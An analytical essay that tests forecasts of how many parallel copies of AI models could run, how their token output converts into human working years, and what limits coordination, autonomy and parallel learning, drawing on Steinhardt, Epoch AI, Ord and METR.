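Epoch AI's Blackwell model offers a rough check. Its 3.4 million chips have about ten times the computing power of this fleet, so a tenth of the earlier result, 50 million to 2 billion tokens a second, should apply here. The example falls inside that range. The AI model's size is the least certain input because OpenAI doesn't publish it. With a trillion active parameters, the same chips would run about 5 million copies.

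OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 could run over 30 times as many copies as Steinhardt forecast for 2030 because the model in the example is much smaller than his. His forecast implies a model with about 9 trillion parameters, which needs 91 times as much compute per token as the one in the example. With a model that large, OpenAI's chips could run only about 570,000 copies.

The hardware in the example is weaker than Steinhardt's. It delivers about 9 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second, a third of what a cluster would need to finish a 10²⁸ FLOP run in 1.2 years. It is that close to a 2030 training cluster because it is half of a company's entire stock of chips, which is far more than one training run needs. At 40% utilisation, all of OpenAI's chips could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in a little over eight days.

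These numbers can also be used to test Amodei's expectation that a training cluster will run "millions of instances". He expects each instance to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which is more demanding than Steinhardt's 5. The 50 million copies in the example are equivalent to about 5 million at 10 times human speed, or fewer than 500,000 at 100 times, because running copies that fast reduces total throughput. So at the end of 2025 a company could already run millions of instances of a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10 times human speed, though on its inference chips and not on a single training cluster. It could not yet do this with a model ten times larger. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and two more years at that rate would be enough to run about 8 million copies of the larger model at 10 times human speed by the end of 2027.

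## Turning copies into human labour

Steinhardt's human-years are much longer than working years. A copy running without pause works 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. In working years, his 1.8 million becomes

1.8 million × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 7.9 million,

and his range of 0.4 to 10 million becomes about 1.8 to 44 million. One copy at human speed puts in the hours of 4.4 full-time workers.

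In 2024 Rose Hadshar compared Steinhardt's numbers with real workforces. Doing 1.8 million human-years of work in 2.4 months, as Steinhardt suggested, would take about 40 million people. That is more than the world's 30 million or so software engineers and close to Germany's labour force of 44 million. But a cluster that took 1.2 years to train the model could run only 1.5 million copies at human speed, which would work as many hours as 6.6 million people.

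Hadshar also estimated how much work various groups do in a day, measured in the same 8,760-hour years. She used the first headcounts she found online.

| Group | Human-years of work per day |
|---|---|
| All PhD students | just over 8,000 |
| A million AI copies | 2,500 |
| US Department of Defense | nearly 2,000 |
| Amazon | 900 |
| All mathematicians | just over 400 |
| All AI researchers | nearly 200 |
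| Google DeepMind | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 0.3 |

A million copies would therefore work more than ten times as many hours as all AI researchers together. Hadshar wrote that they would do "thousands of times" the work of the last three companies combined, but her numbers give about 940 times.

These comparisons measure labour only if a copy does as much work in 30,000 tokens (an hour's output at human speed) as a person does in an hour.

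### How many tokens does an hour of work take?

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks its models could already do. It first worked out how many tokens GPT-5 processed each day, in two ways:

- OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference, enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
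- ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software developers' use, that gives 20 trillion tokens.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers this represents depends heavily on the conversion.

| Basis for one worker | Digital workers |
|---|---|
| Human thinking speed: 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day | 80 million |
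| 100,000 tokens per hour of human work | 24 million |
| 1 million tokens per hour of human work | 2.4 million |
| The brain's computing power: 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | about 100,000 |

The first row uses Steinhardt's method, which treats a token of model output as equal to a token of human thought. The next two rows use software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and times skilled people on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. Epoch AI combined the token-based methods to get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

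The last row divides OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the brain's, as Cotra's approach does. Epoch AI describes the result, 100,000, as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only 70 times smaller. The 100,000 figure also assumes brains that run day and night. For eight-hour workers, the number would be about 350,000.

The task-based rate is the most useful one for checking Steinhardt's estimate because it measures finished work. It replaces his 30,000 tokens an hour with 100,000 to 1 million, so his 1.8 million human-years shrink to

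between 54,000 and 540,000 human-years,

or about 240,000 to 2.4 million working years. Korba's higher rate for inner speech, 4,200 words a minute, comes to about 335,000 tokens an hour, near the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale. The two methods have nothing in common, so their agreement is some reason to think that Steinhardt's human speed is too low by a factor of around ten.

The number of tokens that corresponds to an hour of human work will vary by task and by model. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. On the other hand, METR's human testers came to each task without background knowledge. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner, so an hour of that person's work would correspond to more tokens.

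### Spending more tokens on each task

Models often give better answers when they reason for longer, so a developer can improve results by using more tokens per task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains how this reduces the number of copies. Suppose a new model owes its abilities to using 100 times as many tokens per task. When the model is ready, its owner can use it for only 1% as many tasks as if the same abilities had come from a larger training run, because the chips produce the same number of tokens but each task uses 100 times as many.

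The 1% somewhat overstates the loss, because a larger training run usually produces a model that needs more compute to run. By Ord's rule of thumb, 100 times the inference is equivalent to about 25 times the training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 25 times the compute has 5 times as many parameters, so the same chips could handle only a fifth as many tasks. Compared with that model, using 100 times the inference reduces the number of tasks 20-fold rather than 100-fold.

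GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the same argument, and *Scaling inference*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, uses it to challenge Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers. Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long debugging task costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, against $50 to $100 for an engineer. If GPT-5 used 100 times as many tokens, the task would cost $100 to $1,000.

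The main reply is that inference keeps getting cheaper. Ord himself estimated in early 2025 that leading labs might already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres that could serve GPT-4, thanks to more hardware and better algorithms. Developers can also train a new model to give the slow model's answers without the long reasoning, though Ord was unsure how much this would help. His argument therefore applies to the period just after a model's release, which could still be long. Even if capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as it recently did for agents, it would take about three years to make up for a 100-fold increase in tokens per task.

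GPT-5 already reasons at length, so the range of 54,000 to 540,000 human-years includes much of this effect. Dividing that range by another 100 would count many of the same tokens twice.

### Which work suits parallel copies

Steinhardt named three limits on what his digital workforce could do. Its skills would differ from a person's, so it would do some easy things badly and some hard things well. It would need data from the outside world, and experiments take time and money. Each copy could work alone for only a limited time before it got stuck.

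He therefore expected the largest effects in work that the models are good at, that needs only data that is quick to collect, and that can either be split into reliable pieces or have its results checked automatically. Mathematics fits best, since it takes only thinking and writing, and one can tell when a theorem has been proved. The field is also small, with 3,000 mathematicians in the United States by Steinhardt's count. He thought that every few days the copies could produce at least ten times as much as mathematicians produce in a year.

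This holds up fairly well even with the task-based rate. On a cluster that took 1.2 years to train the model, the copies would do between 540 and 5,400 working years of labour a day. They would need between six days and eight weeks to match ten years of work by 3,000 mathematicians. These figures measure hours of work, though, and the copies could spend many of those hours proving the same easy theorems.

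For machine learning research, Steinhardt expected models to run experiments and write up the results while people chose the direction. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reports a similar division of labour, in which its researchers often run several coding agents at once but still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, such as the number of experiments.

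Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports later OpenAI figures showing that the agents' performance varies by task. They completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. More copies of the same agent would get through more training-run checks, but they wouldn't help much with tasks the agent can't do at all.

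### How long a copy can work alone

Steinhardt's "very rough" guess was that a model in 2030 could run for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside feedback. At 5 times human speed, it would need one or the other every several hours.

This matters more when there are many copies. Suppose 1.5 million copies work at human speed, and each needs ten minutes of a person's attention after every three eight-hour days of work. The copies run around the clock, so each would need one check-in a day, and together they would occupy about 31,000 people full time. Customers would do much of this checking for a commercial product, but a lab using the copies for its own research would have to find the staff. Epoch AI puts the combined headcount of the frontier labs at roughly 10,000.

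METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a measurement of autonomy. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

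Steinhardt was forecasting how long a model can keep going, while a time horizon measures how hard a task it can do. A time horizon of 27 hours, which is more than three working days, therefore doesn't show that models have reached his 2030 forecast four years early. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the problems out. An example of a long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

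The two measures can differ greatly. If a model used tokens at GPT-5's rate, it would need 2.7 to 27 million tokens for a 27-hour task, and a copy writing at human speed would take 90 to 900 hours to produce them. But a 50% success rate is too low for an unsupervised copy, and METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but moved the doubling time by less than 10%.

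Results on real work are less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

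### Do more agents get more done?

A thousand copies working on a thousand unrelated problems should do about a thousand times as much work as one copy. Each copy adds less when they all work on the same problem, and several groups have measured how much less.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse wherever a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because the overhead of coordinating outweighed what was left to gain. That threshold is at best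 a rough guide, because the model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in results.

Because the budget was fixed, each agent in a team had fewer tokens to work with. The owner of a million copies would have enough tokens to avoid this problem, but *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rises with the number of agents, peaks and then falls, while token use grows with the square of the number. On logical reasoning, including abstract algebra, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell by 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight, as redundant and conflicting lines of reasoning interfered. The result is weak evidence against Steinhardt's view of mathematics, because the model dates from 2024 and a program that checks proofs could reject the bad arguments.

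Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), identical agents voted on answers. The first few improved accuracy, but the gain from each further agent soon fell to almost nothing, while agents that differed from one another added more. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula, fitted to a small pilot run, for how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Depending on the settings, that number either keeps growing with the team or levels off. A million copies of GPT-2030 would start out identical, so their owner would have to vary their instructions, tools or information to make them differ.

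AI research is the best test so far of what happens when a field gets a lot of extra AI labour. METR assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3). METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the speed-up, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

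Tom Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments holds research back. He still thinks the shortage could limit research later. This seems especially likely with a million copies, since the chips that run them can't run experiments at the same time.

Judgement may be another limit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none useful. Running more copies would have produced more designs, which someone would still have had to read.

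### Learning in parallel

Steinhardt also estimated how fast the copies could learn, crediting the argument to the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Copies of a model have identical parameters, so their owner can average what each one learns and apply the result to all of them. If a million copies each learn for a day at human speed, every copy gains from a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded to 2,500. He expected little loss from learning in parallel, because developers already train models on batches of millions of tokens.

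The estimate leaves out the compute needed for learning. Writing a token and then learning from it takes four times as much compute as just writing it, so a cluster that can run 1.5 million copies could run only about 375,000 if they learned from everything they wrote. Those copies would do about 1,000 years of work a day.

A commenter on LessWrong made the more basic objection that a model learning by answering users' questions does not look for gaps in its knowledge, follow up what it finds or connect it to what it already knows, as people do when they study. Users also tend to ask for things they expect the model to do well, so it gets the least practice where it is weakest.

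This seems right about learning from ordinary use, which was Steinhardt's example. A model learns far less from a million people asking for help with similar emails than a person would from 2,500 years of study. Developers can do better by choosing the problems themselves, as they do in reinforcement learning, but they would need enough good problems for a million copies.
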